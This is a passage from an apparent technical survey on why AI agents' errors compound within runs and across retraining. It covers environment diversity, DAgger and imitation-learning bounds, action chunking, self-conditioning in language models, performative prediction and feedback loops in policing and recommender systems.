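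Other studies found smaller effects in the same direction. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) started from 17,558 command-line environments with one task and one solution each. Doubling the number of environments raised the test score from 53.2 to 56.0, while adding a second task or a second solution per task raised it only to 53.8 or 53.9. The 56.0 is reported with a figure of 3.3, apparently the spread over repeated runs, so the gain may be partly luck. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, compared 10 environments with 80, using 3,000 recordings in total in both cases, and describes the gain as modest.

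*EnvFactory* (2026) trained agents on 50, 75 and 85 environments and reports diminishing returns. But the last step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the step before, so a smaller gain was to be expected.

Adding training environments can also make an agent worse. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 200 environments that an agent perceives through images and found that performance rose and fell as they added more. From recordings of agents at work, they identified 72 core abilities, such as locating a target. They then selected 30 environments one at a time, favouring those that required new abilities and avoiding those that resembled earlier choices or pushed the model's parameters in the opposite direction.

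The smaller model scored 9.5 on multi-step tasks in unseen environments before training, 8.3 after training on all 200 environments, and 12.2 after training on the selected 30. Training on 30 environments drawn at random across categories gave only 7.1, so which environments were used mattered more than using fewer of them. Without the check for conflicting parameter changes, the score was 6.8.

These conflicts seem to come largely from the images. When Zhu and colleagues converted a set of environments to text, one model trained on all of them did 1.3% worse than separate models for each environment. The gap was 10.7% for the image versions. They also kept the total computing budget fixed, and they acknowledge that some environments may not have received enough training. Training on all 200 environments might work better with a larger budget.

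The results of He and of Zhu are compatible if agents benefit from having to learn a wider range of abilities, since the number of environments is only a rough proxy for that range. Researchers have no settled way to measure it. Li and colleagues report that methods for checking whether an environment works correctly are well established, but that methods for assessing diversity are under-researched.

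### Missing examples of recovery

Agents that learn from demonstrations also see few examples of recovering from a mistake, because competent people rarely make one. Suppose the shop's staff open the wrong order in one case in 200. Ten thousand conversations would then contain about 50 examples of somebody noticing the error and going back. If the developers keep only the conversations that went smoothly, none of these remain. An agent that opens the wrong order in one case in 20 would face this situation 500 times in ten thousand cases, with no example to follow. Adding more smooth conversations would not help, because they don't show what to do after a mistake.

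vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), about an agent that operates phone apps through the screen, finds the same fault in how developers usually collect data. They keep clean successes and discard failures and anomalies, although the discarded recordings contain the scarcest information about correcting mistakes. Simulated phones narrow the data further. According to vivo AI Lab, they cannot reproduce the pop-up advertisements, CAPTCHAs, account problems, network delays and differences between app versions that cause most failures in real use. An agent that has practised only on an orderly simulated phone may never have had to close an advertisement before continuing.

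Developers have a reason to filter out failed recordings. An agent trained to imitate will copy a wrong step as readily as a right one, and a failed recording often stops before anyone corrects the mistake. To learn from the failure, the agent needs to see the correct action after the mistake, which somebody may have to add. vivo AI Lab therefore repairs failed recordings before training on them.

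People can also demonstrate from a wider range of starting points, including awkward ones, which provably limits compounding error under certain conditions. Reinforcement learning can also provide part of what narrow demonstrations leave out, because the agent makes its own mistakes during practice and can learn from the consequences, at least for the mistakes its practice environments allow.

### Randomized simulation

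Simulation can supply situations that recorded data lacks. One common method, *domain randomization*, trains an agent in many randomly varied versions of a simulator instead of a single accurate one. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, distinguish visual randomization, which varies features such as lighting, textures and backgrounds, from dynamics randomization, which varies physical properties such as mass and friction. OpenAI used dynamics randomization to train a robotic hand in simulation, varying the size, mass and friction of objects, and the trained policy worked on the physical hand.

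The Rusting Pendulum from the previous section shows how this works. The developer doesn't know how stiff the real hinge will be, so they choose a range for the friction coefficient b, say from 0 to 1. At the start of each practice run, the simulator draws a value from that range without revealing it to the agent. The agent tries to balance the rod, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to increase the average reward over all the draws. After many runs, the developer freezes the policy and installs it on the real hinge. If the range was well chosen, the real friction falls within the range the agent practiced on.

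What the agent can learn depends on what it observes. In the pendulum's equation, friction slows the rod by bω per unit of time, and cancelling this takes an extra torque of ml²bω/3. For a rod of mass 1 and length 1 turning at 3 radians per second, the extra torque equals b. An agent that observes only position and velocity has to choose the same torque whatever the friction, so it would probably settle on an extra torque near the average of 0.5, which is too much for a clean hinge and too little for a rusty one. An agent that also remembers its recent actions can do better, because it can infer b from how far its last push moved the rod.

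In the experiment by Behdin and colleagues, such an agent might have coped with the rust for a while, even with a frozen policy. But rust that brought b to 2 would put the friction outside the range it had practised. Training on a wider range would cover that case, though the agent would then practise less at each level of friction and, if it had no memory, its policy would be a worse compromise between the levels.

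Randomization also cannot vary what the simulator leaves out. Liu and David note that simulators often ignore air resistance, changing light or sensor delays, and that artificial noise rarely matches the complexity of real operating conditions. If the simulated hinge has no bolt, varying its friction cannot prepare the agent for a loose bolt. The video game tests have the same limit because their levels came from the same generator as the training levels. Even with 10,000 levels, the results show only that an agent can handle what that generator produces.

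For language model agents, variation that is easy to produce may help little. In the table above, drawing new problems or starting states inside the same environment reduced the loss by only about 5% per doubling. Generated environments can be more useful if they differ in substance. He and colleagues replaced real environments with generated ones while keeping the total amount of data fixed. Success dropped 5% below the level with real environments alone only when generated environments outnumbered real ones by about nine to one. For generated tasks, the same drop came at about three to one. They attribute the difference to generated environments being programs, whose behaviour is checked every time they run.

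### Whether pretraining already covers enough

A large pretrained model's training text covers presents, couriers and consumer law, so the model may not need the shop's records to learn that the recipient of a present is not the person who paid. Robotics offers strong evidence that broad pretraining can fill such gaps. In the water-pouring experiment, Lin and colleagues' robot scored 0.90 when they started from a vision model pretrained on a large collection of images, but 0.03 when they trained the same network from scratch on the same demonstrations.

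But the pretrained vision model was not enough by itself. When Lin and colleagues left it unchanged and trained only the part of the policy that chooses movements, the policy scored 0.00. The benefit of pretraining also depends on how diverse the pretraining data is. In tests by Shi and colleagues, robots scored 0.28 without robot pretraining, 0.33 after pretraining on a tenth of the scenarios, and 0.58 after pretraining on all of them.

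Language models pretrained on broad text still improve when trained in new environments. All the models that He and colleagues trained were pretrained, yet the number of environments mattered more than anything else they varied. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started with a small reasoning model that had already received over 20,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, by which point further training hardly improved it. More training on its original problems raised its average score on six reasoning tests by 0.49 percentage points. Training it in 400 new environments raised the score by 3.37 points with less than a third of the computing power. Diversity may not explain the whole difference, because the new environments also adjusted their difficulty to the model. The environments contained reasoning problems rather than tasks that require long series of actions.

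That model had 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest that He and colleagues trained had 14 billion. Much larger models may need fewer new environments, but He and colleagues leave testing this to future work. But some information the refund agent needs is not in any public text. For example, the agent may have learned from public text how presents work, but not that the shop's order search returns nothing when a recipient gives their own name instead of the buyer's. Developers can add this to the agent's instructions, but only if someone has noticed it.

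## How small errors grow when an agent acts on their results

Suppose the refund agent chooses the wrong action at one step in a thousand. A test that replays old staff conversations would make this look harmless, because every step starts from a situation that staff created. In real use, each step starts from the result of the agent's own last action, so errors can compound.

### The quadratic bound

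*Imitation learning* trains a policy to copy an expert, such as the shop's best employee. Its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, treats each recorded situation as a separate input and the expert's action as the right answer. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the extra loss from a cloned policy's mistakes can grow with the square of the horizon, the number of steps in the task.

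Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. The imitator's error rate ε is the chance that its action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states (situations) that the expert visits. Until its first mistake, the imitator has done exactly what the expert would have done. It is therefore still in a state that the expert visits, and its chance of making its first mistake at the next step is at most about ε. In the worst case, that mistake leads somewhere the recordings never covered, and every step from then on costs 1. A first mistake at step t then costs T − t + 1. Multiplying each of these costs by ε and adding them up gives:

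ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

For long runs this is about half of εT². The cost can be higher if the mistakes cluster at the start of the run, where they do the most damage. An average error rate of ε is compatible with a chance of Tε at the first step and no mistakes later, which gives an expected cost of Tε × T. The general bound covers this case too. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write it as:

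J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J is the expected total cost of a run, π is the imitator's policy and π* is the expert's.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, if each mistake affected only its own step, the imitator would average 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 wrong steps per run. If the first mistake makes every later step wrong too, step t is wrong whenever the imitator has made a mistake by step t, which has a probability of 1 − 0.999^t. Adding these probabilities over 100 steps gives an average of 4.9 wrong steps per run, almost 50 times as many. The table repeats the calculation for other values of T.

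| Steps in a run | Cost if mistakes are isolated | Cost if the first mistake spoils the rest | Bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Doubling the run from 100 to 200 steps doubles the number of spoiled steps if each mistake affects only one step, but nearly quadruples it if each mistake spoils the rest of the run. Growth slows in very long runs because a run of T steps cannot have more than T spoiled steps.

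Some tasks come close to this worst case. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. During training, it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own previous prediction. With the same ε and T, the formula for this example gives about 4.7 mistakes per run.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, that collects the examples of recovery that flawless demonstrations lack:

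1. The expert performs the task, and the developers record each state and the expert's action in it.
2. The developers train a policy to imitate all the actions in the dataset.
3. They run this policy and record the states it reaches, including those that its mistakes lead to.
4. The expert gives the right action for each of these states.
5. The developers add the new examples to the dataset and return to step 2. After a set number of rounds, they keep the policy that does best on separate validation data.

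At the shop, an employee would read a conversation in which the agent opened the wrong order and label the next step "search again by order number". Researchers call the recordings from step 3 *on-policy data* because the current policy produced the situations in them. In early rounds, the expert can also control some of the steps. Otherwise a poor first policy may fill the dataset with situations that a better policy would never reach.

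DAgger can restore linear growth because the policy now learns from the states it will actually meet, so its developers can measure ε on those states. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of a run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine a run in which the learner acts for the first few steps and the expert finishes. Letting the learner act for one more step changes the expected cost only if it disagrees with the expert at that step. On average this happens with probability ε, and it adds at most u. Extending the learner's part from no steps to all T steps therefore gives:

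J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

If an expert could always repair a mistake with u = 5, the bound for ε = 0.001 and T = 100 would be an extra 0.5. If nobody can repair a mistake, u may be as large as T, and the bound becomes quadratic in T again. A refund agent that has opened the wrong order can go back in a step or two, and DAgger can teach it to do so. An agent that has paid the wrong customer may never recover the money, and DAgger can't teach it to reverse a payment that is irreversible.

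The guarantee also depends on how well a single policy can handle all the collected states. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, DAgger finds a policy whose error rate on its own states is within about 1/T of the lowest error rate any available policy could achieve on the whole collection. That lowest rate may be higher than the original ε, because the collection includes many awkward states the expert never reached.

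Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. A policy cloned from a human driver did not improve with more laps of data, because most laps looked alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger's policy never fell off. In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so the recordings never showed how to get past an obstacle when standing right beside it. DAgger's policies reached that position during training and learned to get free.

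The gain was much smaller in a handwriting task, where a program read words one letter at a time and used its guess for each letter to help read the next. Accuracy rose from 83.6% with ordinary training to 85.5% with DAgger. Most of the program's input was the image of the current letter, which an earlier wrong guess could not change.

### Imitation without a penalty for long runs

DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training, and researchers have since questioned whether this is always worthwhile. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that under certain conditions, cloning from recordings alone need not become harder as runs get longer.

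Their result depends on the training loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. In the older analysis, the loss measures how often the imitator picks a different action from the expert. Foster and colleagues use the logarithmic loss, which is −log q when the policy gives the expert's action a probability of q. Adding up these losses over a run gives −log of the probability that the policy would produce all the expert's actions in that run. Training therefore fits whole runs, and the chance of departing from the expert anywhere in a run can shrink at a rate that does not depend on the run's length.

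Let n be the number of recorded runs, |Π| the number of policies that the learner chooses between, and R the largest total reward a run can earn. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, the older and newer bounds on the lost reward are, up to constants:

Older bound: RT · log|Π| / n

Newer bound: R · log|Π| / n

If the refund agent earns a single point for closing a case correctly, R is 1 and the newer bound doesn't depend on the horizon. If it can earn a point at every step, R equals T and the loss grows linearly with T, as it does with DAgger on tasks where recovery is easy.

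This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which holds the error rate per step fixed as runs get longer, whereas Foster and colleagues hold the number of recorded runs fixed. A longer run contains more examples of the same decision rule being applied, so either the error rate per step falls or the mistakes are concentrated in a few bad runs.

The newer bound requires that the policy use shared parameters at every step and that the set of available policies include the expert's own. If the learner has to learn a separate rule for each step, the factor T returns. An expert who sometimes chooses at random can also bring back quadratic growth when every step earns a reward, unless mistakes are recoverable in a certain sense. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the trained policies' loss relative to the expert stayed level or fell slightly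 as runs got longer.

The DAgger experiments probably did not meet the requirement that the learner can represent the expert. The kart's controller was a linear function of a 25 × 19-pixel image, which is unlikely to reproduce a human driver exactly. The Mario expert could see the game's internal state, but the learner could not. An imitator with such limits may be unable to stay on the expert's path however many recordings it has. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies this case and gives a condition under which efficient algorithms can still avoid quadratic growth. Foster and colleagues themselves expect cloning to be unstable in some practical settings and expert corrections to help there, but they consider existing theory too coarse to explain when.

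### Exponential growth with continuous actions

A refund agent that chooses between "refund" and "refuse" can match the expert exactly. A robot that sets a motor's torque will almost always be slightly off, so the size of its errors matters more than how often it makes one. A simple model shows how these small errors can build up. Let d be the robot's distance from the expert's path. At each step, the robot adds a new error of 0.001, and the machine and the policy's reactions together multiply the existing distance by a factor a:

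dₜ₊₁ = a·dₜ + 0.001

If a = 0.9, old errors fade and the distance never exceeds 0.01. If a = 1, the errors add up, and the distance reaches 0.1 after 100 steps. If a = 1.1, the distance grows exponentially and is about 138 after 100 steps, so even the quadratic bound would be far too low.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such growth can occur in systems that seem safe. In the problems they construct, the effect of a small push dies away exponentially fast, both without control and under the expert's control. The expert's policy is smooth and deterministic. An imitator with an equally simple policy can still make larger errors when it acts than it makes on the expert's recordings, by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. This holds for every algorithm that learns only from the recordings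 and produces a smooth policy of this kind, even if the policy adds random noise that does not depend on the state.

The proof uses two possible machines, each with its own expert. The imitator cannot tell from the recordings which machine it will control. Each expert's steering keeps its own machine stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would keep either machine stable but would fail to copy the expert. Any policy that copies the recorded actions well will amplify small errors on at least one of the machines.

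For machines that are unstable when left alone, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that on some tasks, no method that relies only on the expert's ordinary recordings can avoid exponential growth in errors. This is a worst-case result, so it shows that such tasks exist but not how many real robots face one.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that simple behaviour cloning keeps compounding error limited if the expert's smooth control stabilises the machine and the recorded runs are sufficiently "spread". Spread recordings cover the region around the expert's usual path, not just the path itself, so the imitator can learn how the expert responds to being slightly off course in any direction that matters.

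Adding random noise to an expert's actions during a task pushes the machine off course, so the recordings include the expert's corrections. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that this keeps errors from growing exponentially without repeated questioning of the expert, provided the expert's control can absorb small disturbances.

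In a simulated running task, this noise worked about as well as more complex methods that alternate between training and data collection. With a simulated humanoid, DAgger could do worse than simple noise, partly because poor learned policies produced poor runs to learn from. On-policy data is therefore not always the best source of recovery examples, particularly when the early policy fails so badly that it mostly reaches states a competent policy would rarely reach.

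### Action chunking

Robot developers commonly use another remedy, *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation. The robot carries out some or all of the sequence before it makes another observation. A robot that acts 15 times a second and executes chunks of ten actions makes a new decision only every two-thirds of a second.

Action chunking can reduce errors even though the robot ignores new information while it completes a chunk. The usual explanation is that chunking shortens the horizon. A run of 100 steps contains only ten decisions if each covers ten steps, so an error has fewer chances to influence the next decision. Other explanations are that chunks preserve the smooth, connected movements of a human demonstrator and that predicting several actions helps a network learn more useful features.

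Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit of chunking to stability. In a system that settles down by itself, an imperfect policy can amplify its own small deviations by reacting to them. It does not react during a chunk, which gives the deviations time to fade. Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently long chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially in such systems. Many robot arms are plausibly stable in this way, because the policy only chooses target positions and a fast low-level controller steers the arm towards them. The proof covers experts whose actions depend only on the current, fully observed state, so chunking can help even when there are no human habits for it to capture.

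Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested the usual explanations by building policies that share some features of chunking but not others. A *delayed policy* chooses a new action at every step, but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. It makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy, so it should gain nothing if chunking worked only by reducing the number of decisions.

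They compared success rates on Libero and Robomimic, two collections of simulated manipulation tasks. In the table, the random-delay policy draws a new delay at every step.

| Tasks | Latest observation only (%) | Chunks (%) | Fixed delay (%) | Random delay (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
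| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90, a fixed delay did better than chunking, so fewer decisions cannot explain why chunking works there. Lazzati and colleagues argue that an old observation helps because the robot had drifted less at that point, so the observation looks more like the training data. They also prove that, for smooth systems, delays and chunks of the same length have the same upper bound on compounding error, provided the policy can predict the expert's actions equally well that far ahead.

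Delayed observations also help a policy copy human pauses. When people demonstrated how to open a drawer, they stopped at the handle for several steps before pulling. The scene barely changes during the pause, so the latest observation alone doesn't show how long the arm has waited. A policy that receives only that observation learns to move with some probability at each step, and may pull too early. An older observation, from before the arm reached the handle, indicates how long the pause has lasted.

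A fixed delay does not explain all of chunking's benefit on Robomimic, especially on Tool Hang. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to *implicit ensembling*. A chunking policy learns to predict the same action from observations of many different ages. This resembles training several models and combining their predictions, which often makes them more reliable. Random delays use all these learned relationships without executing a chunk, and they recovered most of the missing performance. On Square and Tool Hang they still fell about three points short of chunking, and the reported standard errors suggest that this gap is too large to be due to chance.

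The researchers then trained several separate chunking policies and combined them. The success rate on Transport rose from 12.6% to 41.5%, which supports the idea that combining predictions helps. In three tasks on a real robot arm, with 50 attempts per method on each task, random delays worked as well as chunking or better.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues prove that chunking is sufficient to prevent exponential error growth in certain stable systems. The delay experiments indicate that chunking is often unnecessary, because a policy can react at every step and still do well if it reacts to old enough information. Whether chunking is needed also depends on how often the robot acts. Most of the comparisons by Lazzati and colleagues used 15 to 20 actions a second. At 50 to 60 a second, delayed policies could not match chunking, but treating each group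 of five actions as one unit improved them significantly. Smooth action sequences therefore matter at high action rates, perhaps because a human demonstrator changes course far less often than the robot records an action.

### How far a language model gets before its first mistake

Language models choose words and tool calls from a finite set, so the exponential result for continuous actions does not apply to them directly. They can still fail at long tasks through mistakes that are rare at each step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a simple model of this. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes H steps without a mistake with probability p^H. To find the length at which this falls to a chosen success rate s, set p^H = s and take logarithms:

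H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5, H is about 69 steps when p = 0.99 and about 693 when p = 0.999. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step makes H ten times as large. Progress that looks small on short tests can therefore matter a great deal on long tasks, which is the effect the paper's title refers to. In a 24-step refund case, the same improvement would raise the chance of a flawless run from 79% to 98%.

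Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon sharply. If the shop wants nine runs in ten to be flawless, an agent with p = 0.999 can manage only about 105 steps. The formula assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake and that p stays the same throughout the run. The horizon it gives is too short if the agent can notice that it has opened the wrong order and go back, and too long if the agent's accuracy falls as the run goes on.

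### Accuracy that falls during a run

Sinha and colleagues used a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge to test whether p stays constant. They gave a model a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If the total was 40 and the word was "apple", worth −12, the right answer was 28. In the main experiment, models gave each answer without writing out any reasoning.

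All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models went more turns without a mistake than smaller ones, although the task did not require any extra knowledge they might have had.

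Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs continued. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. An early wrong total therefore did not automatically make later turns count as mistakes, so the decline must have had another cause.

The models might have done worse later in a conversation because it was longer, or because seeing their own mistakes made them more likely to make others. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and controlled how many were wrong. They measured accuracy at turn 100, so the length of the conversation was the same in every condition.

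Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added more errors to the history, which they call *self-conditioning*. They suggest this happens because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

Increasing model size largely solved the problem of length, at least for 100 turns, but it did not solve self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still dropped as the history contained more mistakes.

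The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 thinking models, which produce reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task instead of continuing the text in the most likely way. The set-up also removed the reasoning from previous turns, so the models reasoned afresh at each turn. The researchers read this reasoning and found that it did not refer to earlier answers.

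Asking models to check their work was less effective. Gemma 3 models did better at first when they had to verify the previous total at every turn, but the extra text filled their context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and their accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Showing a non-thinking model only its most recent turns helped, because fewer old mistakes remained in view. This works for a running total because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, but a refund agent shown only recent turns might lose the order number.

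Reasoning also increased how much models could do in a single turn. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, large non-thinking models could not reliably add more than six numbers in one turn without writing out their reasoning. With reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432 and GPT-5 could add 2,176, both with at least 80% accuracy. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures are a better guide to the effect of reasoning than to current limits.

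Mistakes by agents that use tools can have effects outside the conversation. A thinking model may ignore a wrong answer in its history but still have to deal with a refund it paid to the wrong person. Without self-conditioning, one cause of compounding error is gone, but the cause Ross and Bagnell described remains, in which a mistake changes the situation the agent faces.

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work by reading annotated records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that a similar pattern appeared in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These percentages are much weaker evidence than the running-sum experiment,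 because nobody varied the agents' histories and the researchers had to judge which failures counted. An agent may also repeat a failed search because it doesn't know a better one.

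## How an agent's actions and updates spoil its later training data

When the refund agent pays a false claim, the shop's log records the payment as an approved refund. If engineers later retrain the agent on that log, they teach it to pay similar claims. So errors can grow from one round of learning to the next, as well as from step to step within a run.

### Retraining on data that the model has changed

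Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied models whose predictions influence the outcomes they predict. In their example, a bank charges more interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default, and the extra interest makes these borrowers more likely to default. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on its predictions. Each round of retraining fits a new model to the data that the previous one brought about:

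θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ)

A model is at a *stable point* if retraining returns the same model. Such a model fits the data it brings about better than any other model would fit those same data.

Suppose that 10% of borrowers would default at the bank's lowest interest rate. Each percentage point of predicted risk raises the interest enough to add another a points to the true default rate. If the bank predicts θ% for everybody, it observes a default rate of 10 + aθ, and retraining makes this the next prediction:

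θ' = 10 + aθ

| Round of retraining | Predicted default rate, a = 0.5 (%) | Predicted default rate, a = 1.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 53.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 |
| 6 | 19.7 | 99.3 |

With a = 0.5, each change is half as large as the one before, and the prediction settles at 10/(1 − 0.5), or 20%. With a = 1.2, each change is larger than the last, so the prediction grows without limit, though a real default rate would stop at 100%.

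Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if:

ε < γ/β

The constant ε limits how far the data distribution can move per unit change in the parameters, γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change with the parameters or the data. In the bank example with squared-error loss, γ = β and ε = a, so the condition is a < 1. When ε ≥ γ/β, retraining can fail to converge.

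A stable point can still be a bad outcome. At 20%, the bank's predictions are exactly right, so a test on current data would find no fault, even though the interest charges cause half of the defaults. Under further conditions, Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable point lies near the model with the lowest loss on the data that results from its use. But this bound can be loose. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where ε is small enough for retraining to converge, but it converges to the model with the highest such loss.

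Predictions can also make themselves wrong. Imagine a road with a ten-minute delay when drivers expect none, where each minute of forecast delay diverts enough drivers to cut the real delay by 1.2 minutes. A forecast of 0 leads to a delay of 10, and a forecast of 10 leads to no delay. If engineers retrain the model on only the latest data, its forecasts alternate between 0 and 10 forever. If they retrain it on the latest two rounds of data combined, the next forecasts are 5, 2, 5.8, 5.3 and 3.3, and they settle at about 4.5.

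*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that using data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems. Another method in the review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) adds a penalty that prevents large jumps between successive models. Neither method works in every case. When a = 1.2, for example, combining two rounds of data would only slow the divergence of the bank's predictions.

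The theory of Perdomo and colleagues also assumes that the same model always leads to the same data. At the refund desk, couriers, fraudsters and managers change the data too, so retraining may have no fixed point.

### Outcomes only where the agent acted

An employer learns how well the people it hires perform, but not how well the applicants it rejected would have done. Similarly, if the refund agent asks for photographs only when a claim concerns a phone, it can discover faked photographs only among phone claims. Retraining on these discoveries would lead it to check phone claims even more often.

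*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this effect in software that uses past incidents to decide where to send police. In its simplest model, one officer covers two areas. An urn holds balls of two colours, one colour per area, and their proportions represent the software's current estimate of where crime happens. Every day the officer draws a ball, returns it and visits the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn.

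If both areas have the same crime rate, the officer's visits should split evenly between them, but the long-run split depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the second area's share of visits approaches 100%, even though only 52% of the crime happens there. The officer finds slightly more crime in that area, which leads to more visits and more discoveries, while the other area contributes less and less data.

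Crime reports from residents can limit this effect, because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. The table applies Ensign and colleagues' formula to the same two crime rates. A correct allocation would send 47.6% of visits to the area with less crime.

| Weight of residents' reports in the data | Share of visits to the area with less crime |
|---|---|
| 100% | 47.6% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
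| 10% | 37.6% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 0% | 0% |

Even a little independent information removes much of the distortion if it is accurate. The calculation assumes that residents report crime in proportion to its true rate. If people in one area distrust the police and rarely call them, the reports introduce another bias.

Ensign and colleagues also show that adjusting the software's input data can let it learn the true crime rates. A standard statistical correction illustrates how. It counts each crime found in an area as 1/p crimes, where p is the probability that the officer would visit that area. An area with crime rate λ then adds p × λ × 1/p, or λ, to the data on an average day, regardless of how often the officer visits. The correction requires that every area keep some chance of a visit, because an agent has no data to reweight from situations in which it never acts.

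The urn model explains the mechanism but does not measure its effect in a real city. Ensign and colleagues cite Lum and Isaac (2016), who simulated the use of PredPol, a commercial policing system, on drug crime in Oakland. When the crimes that the simulated police discovered were fed back into PredPol, its predictions diverged from the estimated distribution of drug use, and it kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods.

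### Recommendations that change what people buy

Recommendation systems have a similar loop, but users can also choose products that the system did not suggest. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulated an online shop using five years of purchases by 2,191 Amazon customers. At each step, some customers made purchases, and each chose from the recommender's list with a fixed probability. Otherwise, the customer chose from a separate set of items, of which 40% were generally popular, 40% came from the customer's own history and 20% were new to that customer. The simulation periodically retrained the recommender on these purchases.

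Individual customers bought a wider range of items, but purchases across the whole shop became concentrated on fewer items because many customers discovered the same new ones. Whether customers also became more alike depended on the recommendation algorithm. The result also depends on how the simulated customers choose without recommendations, since popular items already make up a large part of what they consider.

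An earlier simulation study, *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017), isolates the effect of retraining more clearly. It found that training on choices the system had already influenced made users behave more alike and made the recommendations less useful to them. *T-RECS* (2021), a tool for simulating recommenders, reproduced the increase in similarity in a comparison of models trained once, after 50 of 100 steps, with models trained repeatedly.

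However, in one simulation in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022), a recommender trained on its own feedback made users less alike than one trained on randomly sampled choices. Random data removes the influence of past recommendations, but a recommender can still learn from it to suggest the same things to everyone.

### Training on generated data

A model's output can also enter later training data directly. Suppose that 1% of the shop's conversations are about presents, and engineers train a new model on 100 conversations written by the old one. Even if the old model reproduces the true proportions, the chance that none of the 100 conversations is about presents is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model trained only on those conversations would have no examples of presents to pass on to the next model.

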